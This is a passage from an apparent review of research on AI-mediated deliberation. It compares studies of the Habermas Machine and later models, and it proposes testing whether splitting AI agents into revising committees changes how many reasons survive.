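Researchers have tried newer models, but on different tasks. No later experiment repeats the comparison between the Habermas Machine and human mediators with a model more recent than Chinchilla. Anthis and colleagues used later Claude, GPT and Kimi models than Flechtner did, but they measured influence and satisfaction rather than the Deliberative Reason Index. Newer models might score better on that index, but in Kreia Umbelino and Veri's data, more recent models and those with extra reasoning ability did not do consistently better.

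No experiment varied the arrangement of forums. Tessler and colleagues changed whether the machine read people's criticisms, Low and colleagues changed how agents chose a statement, Anthis and colleagues changed who took part and what instructions the agents had, and Flechtner changed the models and their instructions. Each experiment had one discussion, and nobody passed its result to a separate body that could question or reject it. The systemic approach is mainly about that step. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could sit on small committees that revise one another's proposals, but they did not test this.

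A researcher could run such an experiment at little cost. She could put 25 agents in one discussion, or divide the same agents into five committees and have a sixth body revise their reports, and repeat each arrangement hundreds of times. She could also change the order in which the committees work and count how many reasons remain after each step.

Agents that agree from the start leave few defects for another forum to correct, so the arrangement might seem to make no difference even if it would matter a great deal among people. Some of the forums would therefore need to include people, such as residents who receive an AI-written summary of an assembly and can send it back.
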